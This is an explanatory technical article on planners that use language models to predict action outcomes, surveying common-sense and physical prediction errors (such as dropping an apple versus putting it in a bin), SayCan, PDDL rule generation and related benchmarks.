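# Common-sense errors in planners that use language models as world models

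## What it means to plan with a language model's predictions

A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It needs to predict what an action will do before committing to it, and engineers have long used hand-built rules or simulators to make these predictions. Since about 2023, a growing number of them have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of text, and it can answer questions such as what happens when a robot opens a fridge. Many of its answers are right, but some are wrong and still sound sensible, and the planner may be unable to tell which are wrong until the agent has acted.

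### States, actions and transitions

Throwing away an apple is a simple example of a planning problem. The *state* is a description of everything relevant at one moment, for example that the apple is on the counter, the bin is shut and the agent's hands are empty. An *action* is one thing the agent can do, such as walking to the apple, picking it up or opening the bin. A *transition* is the change of state that an action causes. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here 1 once the apple is in the bin and 0 until then. A *policy* is the rule or model that picks the agent's next action.

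A *world model* is anything that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state:

next state = M(state, action)

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, defines M this way and leaves open what it consists of. M may be a prompted language model, a network trained on recorded transitions, or a computer program. A *language-model world model* is a language model that makes the prediction itself, in text or another written form. When an action can have several outcomes, M gives a probability for each possible next state, which *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) writes as T(s′ | s, a). Real agents rarely see the whole state. For example, they can't see inside a closed cupboard. The definitions in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore let the policy and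 the world model use the history of the agent's observations and actions.

M makes two separate predictions about an action. The action's *preconditions* are what must hold before the agent can carry it out (the bin must be open before anything goes in), and its *effects* are what it changes. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) builds a world model from these two parts. An action's *feasibility* is whether its preconditions hold in the present state. A language model can get feasibility right and the effect wrong, as seems to happen with the apple below.

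### Three uses, and a language model that simply acts

The most direct use of M is search. The planner proposes candidate actions, uses M to predict the state after each, and scores the results. It can also feed each predicted state back into M with another action, producing a chain of predictions called a *rollout*. *Tree search* compares many rollouts before the agent acts. RAP and LLM-MCTS, two systems from 2023, established this pattern for language models. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that searching over states can in theory guarantee a correct and even a shortest plan, but only "given access to a reliable world model". If M is wrong, the guarantee applies only to the states M predicts, and the plan may fail in the real environment.

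M can also be used to check proposed actions. Another component, often a second call to a language model, proposes an action. M predicts the outcome, and a judge accepts the action, rejects it or asks for another. This takes less computation than building a search tree. A wrong prediction may lead the judge to reject a good action as easily as to accept a bad one.

A third use is to train a policy before deployment, with M in place of the environment. The policy acts, M returns the next observation, and M or a separate evaluator returns the reward. This is done largely to save money. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes hand-built training environments as prohibitively expensive, hard to extend and limited in the situations they cover. The agent may never use M again after training, but what the policy learned from M's mistakes can remain in its parameters.

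In all three cases, something predicts a next state. A language model that serves directly as the policy reads the situation and names an action without visibly predicting the result. Li and colleagues call such agents reactive. GLAM, which updates a language-model policy from the rewards it earns while acting, also belongs in this category. As Zhu notes, choosing sensible actions usually requires some implicit grasp of their consequences. The distinction is therefore not sharp, but with a pure policy, an observer has to infer that grasp from the choices. "Belief" is a convenient word for both the prediction a language model gives when prompted for one and the prediction its choices imply.

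### The apple and the bin

Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, gave the apple chore to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used a text version of VirtualHome, a simulated house, with rules taken from VirtualHome's documentation and about 450 objects. At each step the program listed every action possible in the current state and the language model picked one, up to 20 actions in total. The task counted as done when the simulator's record contained the relation INSIDE(apple, bin).

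The language model most often picked up the apple, opened the bin and dropped the apple. This would be fine as an answer to a person's question, but in the simulator, DROP only deletes the record that the hand is holding the apple. A different action, PUTIN, is needed to create the INSIDE relation.

| Step | State the plan relies on | State in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | Apple in hand | Apple in hand |
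| Open the bin | Bin open | Bin open |
| Drop the apple | Hand empty, apple in the bin | Hand empty, apple not in the bin |

The agent succeeded in one of 50 runs. It did no better when the language model first outlined the whole plan. Including a list of the objects in the house, with their properties and current states, in the outlining step did not help either, which makes sense if the missing fact was about the verb and not the objects. The simulator also gave the agent no error, because DROP was a legal action that did what its definition specified.

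Adding "you must put the apple in the bin" to the instruction raised the success rate to 40 percent without an outline, and to 88 or 100 percent with one, depending on its format. Deleting DROP from the available actions raised it to 68 percent without an outline and 100 percent with an outline in either format. Borro and colleagues conclude that the language model correctly identified where the apple should end up but wrongly predicted how its environment worked.

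The experiment does not quite establish that reading, though it is the natural one. The language model was acting as a policy, and nobody asked it to predict what would be true after DROP. The successful hint also contains the words "put" and "in", which nearly match the name of the right action, so it may have changed which verb the model chose without correcting any belief about dropping. Asking the model for the predicted state and comparing it with the simulator's record would test this.

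Suppose the language model predicts, as expected, that the apple will be in the bin after DROP. A planner that used this prediction for search would find two plans of the same length, one ending in DROP and the other in PUTIN, and would have no reason to prefer PUTIN, which is the one that works. A checker would approve DROP, and a policy in training would be rewarded for it. In each case, the wrong prediction can lead the planner to choose DROP, which doesn't achieve the goal in the real simulator, and nothing in the planner's calculations shows why.

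A *common-sense error* is a wrong prediction about everyday objects, causes or people that fits what people usually write but not the environment at hand. A *transmitted error* is a wrong prediction that changes which action the agent takes. Many errors don't change the action. For example, if M wrongly predicts that the bin's lid will swing shut after the apple goes in, the plan is just as good.

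Conversely, a plan can fail without a wrong prediction. In the same house, the agent could open the toothpaste only while holding it in one hand with the other hand free, but the language model usually had the agent pick up the toothbrush too before trying. The agent completed the tooth-brushing task in 10 to 12 percent of runs. Telling the language model about the free hand raised success to between 28 and 66 percent, and leaving the tube open from the start raised it to 90 percent or more. Borro and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble working out the order of steps even when it had the relevant fact, a problem that correcting its beliefs would not fix.

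The gap between predicted and actual success also appears outside household tasks. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested plans for the board game Diplomacy inside a language model and then replayed them in the real game engine. When the model did not know the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful in the model than they were in the engine.

### What text teaches and what it leaves out

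Learning to predict words can produce a usable M because people write constantly about actions and their results. Hu and Shu give the example of a text in which someone pushes a bottle and water pours out. A system that learns to continue such passages picks up some of the causal structure behind them. *Making Large Language Models into World Models* found that 2024 models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably state the preconditions and effects of actions. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) likewise reports that language models already cover most of the common dynamics in its test environments, and that adding a few rules improves their predictions considerably. Writing rules with similar coverage by hand would take a long time, even for a kitchen.

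But how often text mentions something doesn't reliably show how often it happens. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted how often certain words and phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crash about once every 122,000 miles and planes once every nearly 80 million. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch *reporting bias*. They think it arises because writers dwell on what is interesting and leave out what readers already know, which follows a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described.

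For a planner, what text leaves out probably matters more than what it overreports, such as murders. Hardly anyone writes down something as obvious as the fact that you cannot grab an object out of reach, or that an object cannot be in two places at once. Instructions skip obvious steps for the same reason. A Robohub article on the making of VirtualHome gives the example of a request to switch on the television and watch it from the sofa, which never mentions picking up the remote control or sitting down. Similarly, "Drop it in the bin" leaves the reader to infer that the hand must be above the opening.

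Language models can still learn facts that writers leave out. A sentence like "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows what the writer expected, and Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining text for such sentences. Larger models do seem to recover some of what goes unsaid. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and found that the language models of the time matched the distorted colour frequencies in text more closely than the human judgements. A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) put similar questions to much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and concluded that scale alone overcomes certain kinds of reporting bias. But colour is an easy case, because an object's typical colour is a single fact that many sentences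 give evidence of, whereas the effect of an action depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Zhu cautions that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long sequences of steps.

Text also describes typical settings, and a particular house may not be typical. Borro and colleagues tested this by starting four of their tasks with the television already on and the bin, fridge and microwave already open. They then ran plans that the language model had written in advance, without changing them. When the planning prompt gave no information about the house, every plan failed, but the model had no way to know what was on or open. When the prompt listed the current state of every object, the plans for watching television worked every time if the television started off, as one would expect it to, but never if it started on. Presumably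 the plans still included the step of switching it on. The other three tasks are less informative, since two of them almost always failed in the ordinary house too and the third, putting salmon in the fridge, went slightly better with the door open.

### False beliefs and beliefs that do not fit

An expectation about the world can be false, as when someone concludes from the newspapers that flying is more dangerous than riding a motorcycle. The belief about the apple is true in most kitchens, where an apple dropped over an open bin does land in it, but the simulator's rules give the word a narrower meaning. *WALL-E* (2024), the predecessor of WALL-E 2.0, uses the term "world alignment" for the task of closing this gap between a language model's prior knowledge and an environment's hard-coded rules. Both kinds of belief count as common-sense errors, because the planner needs predictions that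 are true in the environment where it acts.

Published error reports often fail to separate common-sense errors from violations of a simulator's own rules. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of household plans, found that all the language models it tested wrote plans in which the agent grabs an egg while holding a bowl, or slices a lemon without first picking up the knife. It attributes both errors to a "disembodied understanding of actions". The lemon error fits that description, since a person has to hold a knife to slice with it. The egg error fits less clearly, since a person can hold a bowl in one hand and pick up an egg with the other. That plan fails only because SIMMER's agent can hold just one object at a time.

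A false belief needs correcting in every environment, but a belief that doesn't fit one environment needs only a note about that environment, and the note can cause errors if the agent applies it elsewhere. AI2-THOR, another household simulator, handles dropping and throwing with a physics system. Ai2's *Interactive Physics*, part of the simulator's documentation, describes held objects with different masses and throws with a force in newtons. An apple released above an open bin there could well fall in, so an agent that had learned from the first house that dropping never puts anything in a bin would be wrong in AI2-THOR.

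## Choosing which predictions to ask the language model for

A builder does not have to take all of M from the language model. M includes several kinds of prediction about a state and an action, and a camera, a simulator, a hand-written rule or a separately trained estimate may be a better source for some of them. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, build M from separate programs for the starting state, the effects of actions, the agent's observations and the reward. A language model proposes each program, and the system tests the proposals against data. In experiments that included two search tasks on real mobile robots, this could work better than asking the language model for a plan directly. Dividing M also makes a failed plan easier to diagnose, because the builder can test each part separately.

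### What a wrong answer does to the plan

Suppose a planner has to find an apple that is out of sight, and the language model gives the fridge a probability of 0.6, the cupboard 0.3 and the next room 0.1. The agent looks in the fridge first. If the apple isn't there, the planner rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 for the cupboard and 0.25 for the next room, so the wrong guess wastes only one trip. A wrong guess does lasting harm only if the language model gave the true location a probability of zero, or if the planner treated the best guess as a fact. This makes hidden state, such as an object's location, fairly safe to ask about. LLM-MCTS queries a language model for likely object locations and, separately, for suggested actions.

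Errors about whether an action is possible are easier to detect in one direction than in the other. If M wrongly predicts that an action is possible, the agent tries it, and many environments return an error message or leave the state unchanged. A real robot may spill something first, but the failed attempt still reveals the mistake. If M wrongly predicts that an action is impossible, the planner discards every plan that contains it, so the agent never tries the action and gets no feedback.

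If M predicts a direct effect wrongly, the plan can lack a step it needs, as when M predicts that the apple will be in the bin after DROP. M can also fail to predict that an action makes something no longer true. If it misses that dropping the apple empties the hand, later steps may rely on the agent still holding it.

Some changes happen without the agent, such as a lid swinging shut or someone else moving an apple. If the language model leaves these out, the plan relies on a state that no longer exists when the agent gets there, so the same plan may work when carried out quickly but fail when carried out slowly. Builders can easily overlook this because a prompt that asks what an action will do tends to produce an answer about the action alone. Asking separately what else will have changed takes one more call to the model. Where the answer is unreliable, the agent can look again before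 any step that depends on it.

Predictions of reward or progress determine which plan looks best and when the agent stops. In *Evaluating World Models with LLM for Decision Making*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse choice. Suppose plan A is worth 0.6 and plan B is worth 0.5, and the language model scores A correctly. If it scores B at 0.2, it is off by 0.3, but the planner still picks A. If it scores B at 0.65, it is off by only 0.15, but the planner picks B.

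Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as world models in 31 text games. Both models were worse at predicting the score than at predicting whether the game was over or whether the player had won. It therefore seems better to ask the language model whether the goal condition holds than how many points an action earns. Better still, an ordinary program can check whether the predicted state contains a goal condition such as INSIDE(apple, bin), so the language model only has to translate the request into that condition.

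Some steps need more careful questions than others. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, the later version of the same work, Yang and Wang (2026) report that performance depended mainly on a few key steps and that the number of steps in a task was a poor indicator of its difficulty. In the apple chore, the key step is getting the apple into the bin.

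### Taking feasibility from the robot

Text contains little about what one particular robot can do. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, therefore takes feasibility from elsewhere. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". For every skill, a language model computes how probable the description is as the next step in carrying out the user's instruction. A *value function*, which the team trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete the skill from where it is. The system multiplies the two:

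score(skill) = p(description | instruction) × p(success | state, description)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, the system adds that skill's description to the prompt, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest. Suppose, for illustration, that the language model gives "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find the apple" 0.3. If no apple is in view, the value function might give them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the apple.

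Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. In a mock office kitchen, human raters judged 84 percent of its plans correct, and the robot completed 74 percent of the tasks. When the system used only the language model's score, without the value function, the share of correct plans fell to 67 percent. The drop was largest for 11 instructions that tested whether SayCan took account of the current situation, for example by giving the same request with the task already partly done. The number of correct plans there fell from seven (64 percent) to two (18 percent). In a real kitchen, 81 percent of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 60 percent of the tasks.

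The language model caused 65 percent of SayCan's errors and the value function caused the other 35 percent. On long tasks, most failures came from the language model choosing "done" too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. The value function cannot correct this misjudgment of progress because it estimates only whether an action is feasible.

SayCan also never predicts the next state. In the simulated house with the apple, DROP is feasible, so a value function would give it a high score. The language model already scores it above the alternatives, so the product of the two scores would still favour DROP. A builder could avoid this by training the value function on whether the apple ends up in the bin instead of whether the hand lets go, but would have to know about the problem beforehand. Ahn and colleagues note a related gap: if a skill fails or the environment changes,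 SayCan may not receive the feedback it needs.

Some newer systems keep the fixed list of skills but use a general model for more of the other judgments. In *Pixel* (2026), a household-style robot system, Gemini 3.5 Flash selects skills from the list or reports that the robot doesn't support the request. The same model then compares head-camera images with written criteria to judge whether the robot has finished or is stuck. SayCan lacked this check on the effects of its actions. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) prompts the model, when planning, to look for unmet prerequisites in the image, such as a closed container, and to estimate its own probability of success. The prompt also includes a warning against anchoring on 0.8, presumably because the model's estimates tended to settle there.

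*Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that a model with no training on robot data has a limited understanding of what the robot can do. This seems right for feasibility in particular. SayCan took its scores for usefulness and feasibility from different sources, so a misconception in the language model could not raise both, as it can when one model supplies both judgements.

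### Free text, full states and state differences

The form of the model's answer determines which mistakes a program can find. Free text is the easiest to request. It can describe situations that nobody foresaw, but, as Li and colleagues observe, it does little to enforce consistency or completeness. A paragraph that describes the counter and the bin but never says where the apple is still reads well, and a program has no empty field to flag. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025), the planner works around this by writing each action's preconditions and effects in plain language, along with a question that can be answered from video of the robot. For the apple, the question would be whether the apple is in the bin and the hand is empty.

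A full structured state lists every object with its location and properties in fixed fields. A program can reject a state that puts an apple in two places, and it can compare each field with the simulator's record. But in a house with 450 objects, the language model has to copy hundreds of facts that the action didn't affect, and it may change one by mistake. A value that is well-formed but false also passes the format checks.

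Asking the model only for what an action changes, rather than the full new state, shortens its answer. Yang and colleagues did this and used a program to apply the predicted changes to the old state, which produced the full new one. For DROP, the model would predict two changes, "hand: empty" and "apple: inside bin", and it is easy to see that the second is the one to test. Changes that the model omits are harder to notice, because the program treats anything missing from the list as unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that full states suit compact environments, while lists of changes suit large ones such as web pages, where an action usually alters only a few elements. They also cite an experiment with web agents in which plain-language descriptions of changes worked about as well as raw page code for looking a short way ahead, but got worse fastest as plans grew longer.

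### The apple as a rule

The previous forms give a prediction for one state. A rule gives predictions for every state in which its conditions hold, so the builder can inspect it once and reuse it. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Leaving out the walk to the bin, the simulator's two actions look like this:

```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?o - object)
  :precondition (holding ?o)
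  :effect (not (holding ?o)))

(:action putin
  :parameters (?o - object ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (open ?c))
  :effect (and (not (holding ?o)) (inside ?o ?c)))
```

A program applies a rule to a state *s*, a set of true facts, in two steps. It first checks that all the preconditions are in *s*. Then it removes the facts that the rule makes false and adds those it makes true:

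s′ = (s − removed) ∪ added

If s = {holding(apple), open(bin)}, the program has {open(bin)} after `drop`, which lacks the goal inside(apple, bin). After `putin`, it has {open(bin), inside(apple, bin)}, and the plan is finished. The common-sense error would be a `drop` rule that also contained the effect `(inside ?o ?c)`. A *validator*, a program that checks PDDL files, would accept that rule as long as the rule declared the container properly. But the mistake is on one line, where a person who knows the simulator can find it, and deleting it corrects every plan that uses the rule.

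In basic PDDL, anything a rule doesn't mention stays as it was, so a lid that closes by itself has to be modeled separately. It also has no numeric quantities, but extensions do. *SPAR* (2025), for example, uses language models to write drone-planning domains with numeric operators.

Executable code can represent timers, quantities and chance without special notation. A crash exposes an error immediately, and the builder can replay recorded transitions through the code and compare the results. But errors can stay hidden in branches that no test has reached, so the line that handles an already full bin may remain wrong for months. Code suits games and software with fixed rules. Li and colleagues consider direct prediction by a language model necessary for open-ended everyday situations, which nobody can write down completely.

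### Having a language model write the rules

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL and used a conventional search program to plan. Each prompt described the robot, its physical limits and one action, and listed the *predicates*, such as `holding`, that GPT-4 had defined so far. GPT-4 went through all the actions twice because, on the first pass, it might write the rule for picking something out of a cupboard before it had defined a predicate for whether the cupboard was open.

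Graduate students who knew PDDL then counted 59 errors in GPT-4's rules for 41 actions, of which three were syntax errors and 56 were factual. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rules had more than 350 errors. One of GPT-4's rules let the robot pick up an object with other things stacked on top of it. Another, for mashing food in a blender, listed the food as both in the container and not in it after the action. A program can detect the blender error because the two effects contradict each other, but finding the stacking error requires someone to consider that objects may be stacked.

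The household domain, with 22 actions, accounted for 53 of the 59 errors. The other two domains, logistics and tyre changing, came from the International Planning Competition, and GPT-4 may have remembered parts of them. A later test gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of a domain and asked for the rest. The overlap with known text was far greater for domains from earlier work, including those of Guan and colleagues, than for a newer collection. The household figure is therefore probably the better guide to a new environment.

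A validator reported syntax errors in the rules, and people described factual errors in ordinary language, for example by pointing out that an item can no longer be picked up after it is mashed. GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors in 59 messages. The search program then solved 95 percent of 27 household tasks and all 21 logistics tasks, and failed only when GPT-4 mistranslated the goal. GPT-4 planning alone solved 15 percent of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. When the rules were used only to check GPT-4's own plans, with up to eight rounds of feedback, it solved 48 and 33 percent, respectively.

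These results are good evidence that GPT-4 was better at writing rules than at ordering steps. They are weaker evidence about real houses, because the experiment assumed that the planner knew the true state of every object. An omission that the human correctors also overlooked would probably not have lowered the scores.

Two years later, *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test. It gave 16 language models descriptions of 101 planning domains that named the actions and predicates but left out the preconditions and effects. It scored the resulting rules against reference versions using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model omits a listed condition or adds one of its own. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 for preconditions and 58.8 for effects. After three rounds of feedback on syntax, its scores rose to 65.0 and 67.3.

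Much of that rise may come from the benchmark's scoring, which appears to give zero to files that don't parse. The share of DeepSeek-R1's files that parsed rose from 72.3 to 89.1 percent. Dividing the precondition score by that share, to estimate the score among files that parsed, gives about 80 before the feedback and 73 after. The newly readable files were probably the harder ones, but there is no sign that fixing the syntax made the rules more accurate. In a manual analysis of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors, most involved missing preconditions or effects, which a syntax checker cannot detect.

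*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human correctors with other language-model agents. One searches the web for missing background knowledge, one writes the rules, and two test them by writing unit tests and trying to perform tasks in the resulting world. On the Text2World domains, the system raised the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that parsed from 45.5 to 93.1 percent. Its scores rose from about 34 to 63.7 for preconditions and from about 35 to 68.2 for effects. Dividing the precondition score by the share of files that parsed, as before, gives roughly 75 without the agents and 68 with them, so here too the gain seems to come mainly from more files parsing.

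The planner still needs knowledge of its particular environment, but this knowledge can be quite simple. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) compared detailed reports on failed plans with *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in any successful plan. For example, if the goal is to throw away an apple, one landmark is that the agent holds the apple. The simple landmarks could work as well as the detailed reports, and a person can supply them without knowing PDDL.

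Using another language model as the judge is riskier. In *Text2World*, a language model and human annotators looked for errors in the same rules, and their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which derives rules from a single demonstration, warns that its model-based checks may introduce errors into parts of the rules that were already right.

### Preconditions and effects in ordinary language

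A builder can keep the structure of a rule without the formal notation. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* trained two small language models on cooking, one to list an action's preconditions and one to list its effects, both in plain English. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, more than two thousand plans of about 20 steps each. GPT-4 also compared the predicted preconditions with the current state and, after an action, removed from the state whatever the new effects contradicted.

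The system judged correctly whether an action was possible in 81.5 percent of 200 cases. Half of the actions were possible, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. But GPT-4 had also generated the test material, and GPT-4o had helped turn it into states, so the score measures agreement with those models more than accuracy about real kitchens. Human judges, who saw 30 examples of each kind, accepted 77 percent of the preconditions, 70 percent of the effects and 63 percent of the complete state changes. With so few examples, the true rate for complete state changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 80 percent.

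Neither small model takes the current state as input. If the action reads only "drop the apple", the predicted effects are the same whether the apple is over an open bin or the floor, and the step that updates the state has to account for the difference. In a further test, 83.5 percent of 200 new actions had all their preconditions covered by the effects of known actions, in 9.7 different ways on average. This suggests that a planner would have many routes to choose from. However, a model that leaves out preconditions would also do well on this test, since an action with fewer conditions is easier to satisfy.

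### Choices and checks

The checks below need either a simulator or a few trials in the real environment, and most take only a few lines of code.

| Choice | Benefit | Typical error | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask where hidden objects are | Shorter searches | The true place gets a probability of zero | Look, and keep a small probability for every place |
| Ask whether an action is feasible | Fewer wasted attempts | The planner discards an action that works | Try a sample of the rejected actions |
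| Ask for direct effects | The planner can compare plans before acting | An extra effect, such as the apple being in the bin | Run each action once and compare the records |
| Ask what changes by itself | The plan allows for delays | The model leaves the change out | Let the agent wait, then compare the states |
| Ask about reward or progress | The planner can rank plans | The agent stops too early | Test the goal condition with a program |
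| Answer in free text | Covers unforeseen situations | A missing fact | Ask one question about the fact that matters |
| Answer as a full state | Every field is open to comparison | A mistake in copying an unrelated fact | Flag changes to objects the action didn't involve |
| Answer as a difference | Short answers | A forgotten change | Compare with the difference between two recorded states |
| Answer as PDDL rules | One correction serves every plan | A missing precondition or effect | Run a validator, then one real transition per rule |
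| Answer as code | Handles quantities, timers and chance | A mistake in an untested branch | Replay recorded transitions and list the branches they miss |

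## Physical errors to look for

Trials in the real environment take time, so it helps to know in advance which physical predictions a language model tends to get wrong. It may leave out changes, miscalculate quantities, or assign containers, hands and materials properties they lack. Much of the detailed evidence comes from older models, and some of these errors have since become rare.

### The cup under the tap

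In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) separately measured how well GPT-4 predicted the changes an action makes directly and the changes the environment makes afterwards. In their example, an agent turns on a tap above an empty cup. The action directly changes the tap from off to on, and the cup then fills without any further action.

Wang and colleagues' dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday life and elementary science, such as mixing paint or boiling water. For each game, they followed a winning sequence of actions and recorded what every valid action would do at each step. A state lists all the objects in the game with their properties and positions. The test used a sample of 2,954 transitions, with up to ten transitions that changed the state and ten that didn't for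 each verb.

GPT-4 received the task, the current state, the agent's action where relevant, and one or two worked examples from a game outside the test. In most conditions it also received rules explaining what each action does, what each property means and how it changes over time. A human expert wrote one set of rules, and GPT-4 wrote another from the games' code. Each prediction started from the true state, so errors couldn't build up from one step to the next. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions when the state changed and GPT-4 wrote out the full new state.

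| Rules in the prompt | Changes made by the action | Changes made by the environment | Whole transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 77.1 | 38.6 | 59.9 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 76.1 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| None | 70.8 | 24.4 | 54.1 |

Whole transitions score higher than environmental changes alone because many actions have no further consequences. GPT-4's best score on environmental changes was 49.7 percent, using its own rules and listing only what changed. Wang and colleagues compare this with 77.1 percent for direct changes, but that score came from a different set-up, in which GPT-4 used the expert's rules and listed full states. In that set-up, it scored 38.6 percent on environmental changes.

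The bottom row is the most informative about common sense, because without rules GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned in training. Removing the rules lowered its score by 5 or 6 points on direct changes and 14 to 20 points on environmental ones. But some of this drop has little to do with common sense. For example, a stove in one of these games heats food by a fixed number of degrees per step, which nobody could guess.

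GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. It made most of its errors on properties such as temperature, the time that food had spent above its safe temperature, a camera's aperture and focus, and whether a light bulb was on. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to difficulty with arithmetic, common sense and scientific knowledge. When GPT-4 had to predict the effects of an action and changes in the environment together, it also failed to update some properties that it predicted correctly when asked about the environment alone. This is a good reason to ask about changes in the environment separately.

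The team also compared GPT-4 with people, but only on the five games in which GPT-4 had been worst at predicting direct changes. They sampled 20 transitions from each game, aiming for ten that GPT-4 had got right and ten that it had got wrong. Four team members then predicted the same transitions and averaged 80 percent, against 49 percent for GPT-4. The sampling held GPT-4's score near one half, so the difference doesn't show how far apart people and GPT-4 would be on the whole dataset. But even if the team members got everything right that GPT-4 did, they must also have solved about 60 percent of the cases it failed. In one game, about clean energy, they averaged only 50 percent.

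These are 2024 results. The newest published scores on the same test set appear to be in *RLVR-World* (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the task. That model scored 63.2 percent overall, close to the 64.8 percent the paper lists for GPT-4, but it did better than GPT-4 when nothing changed (83.7 against 73.9 percent) and much worse when something did (33.8 against 51.6 percent). No frontier model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on this test. The 2026 survey by Li and colleagues still cites the 2024 paper for the difficulty of environmental changes and arithmetic. The list of failing properties is therefore a good guide to what a builder should test, but it can't show how often a current model would fail.

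### Containers, hands and materials

The apple that ended up outside the bin is an example of a containment error. GPT-4 made a support error when it wrote a rule that let a robot pick up an object with other things stacked on it. Models also make boundary errors. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) tested language models' predictions for all 100 possible moves in a five-by-five grid. The errors clustered around the edges, where the boundary can block a step. More capable models made fewer errors, and all the models tended to do worse with a minimal description of the rules.

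Plans can also ignore the limits of the agent's body, as in the SIMMER plans with the egg and the bowl. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists physically impossible actions among the main failures of robot planners, but some of the studies it cites date from 2022, including the one that introduced SayCan.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes text questions about materials, such as whether an object floats or sinks. The models scored too low when asked directly, so each question came with two solved examples. The low scores are weak evidence that the models lacked the physical knowledge, because the examples also show what form the answer should take. Ready-made questions like these may cover only a few situations. For instance, the 48 multiple-choice items on containers, dropped objects and visibility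 in *Think Fast* (2026) come from only eight templates.

A plan may also rely on a tool that lacks a necessary property. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't give a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall pass rate, at 54.8 percent. On requests where the tool lacks a necessary property, like the spoon, it passed only 30.3 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best with 52.8 percent.

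Wu and colleagues selected requests that had made a strong reasoning model fail, so these scores don't show how often the errors occur in ordinary use, but they are more informative about what goes wrong. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but complied anyway in 44 percent of cases. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, models that had complied despite identifying the problem could often supply it. A planner may therefore get a better answer by asking whether a slotted spoon can hold water than by asking for the fastest way to carry two litres with one. The first question also leaves out the numbers, and models in the study did worse as the number of irrelevant figures grew.

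### Human folk physics

People have systematic misconceptions about physics too, and a model that learns from their writing might share them. In 1980, the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed university students a drawing of a curved tube lying flat, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it rolled out of the end. Once the ball leaves the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it travels in a straight line. Many students, including some who had studied physics, drew a path that kept curving.

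McCloskey also asked what happens when someone drops a ball while walking. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of the point where the person let go. Many people expect it to fall straight down. He argued that such answers follow from an intuitive theory, similar to one held by medieval philosophers, in which setting an object in motion gives it an internal push, or *impetus*, that gradually runs out. In this theory, a ball that someone merely carries never gets a push, and a ball that has rolled around a bend keeps some tendency to turn. Later work by Mary Kaiser and colleagues found that people did better when the tube was a curved hose with water coming out of it, presumably because they had seen water leave a hose.

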